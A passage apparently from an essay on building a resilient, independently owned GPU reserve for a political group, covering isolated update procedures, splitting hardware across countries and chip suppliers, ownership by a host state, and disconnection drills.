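Isolation protects the reserve from hostile commands but delays security fixes. As a compromise, the owners could download public updates on a separate computer and carry them into the building on a disk. Before installing an update, they could compare its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, with the fingerprints of copies received by customers in other countries. This comparison would detect a special version made for the reserve, but not harmful code that was in everyone's copy and ran only on chips with certain serial numbers.

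They would also have to choose how long to wait before installing an update. Waiting a month would give other customers time to discover any faults in it, but would also give attackers time to exploit the flaws that the update fixes. The public service might need urgent fixes within days, while the analysts' disconnected servers could safely wait much longer.

If the owners split the GPUs evenly between two countries, losing one site would still leave enough to serve 250,000 users, but a training run of 10^26 operations on the remaining 5,000 GPUs would take about 580 days. Buying from two chipmakers similarly divides the stock of spares, because a spare Huawei chip can't replace a broken H100.

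If the host state, Norway, owned the reserve, an entrencher would find it harder to impose sanctions on the owner than if an exiled party owned it, and Norway has customs officers, banks and diplomats to help it obtain parts. But the party would lose its computing power if Norwegian voters elected a government that wanted better relations with the entrencher. The party could reduce this risk by owning the eight separate servers itself.

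Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments regularly practice switching from hosted models to local ones. The owners of a reserve could go further and cut it off from every supplier for a month, while those suppliers were still willing to help fix any problems. A month would be long enough to expose expired licenses, missing passwords and programs that unexpectedly needed a connection. The public service might fail during the exercise, so the owners would have to accept some angry users.
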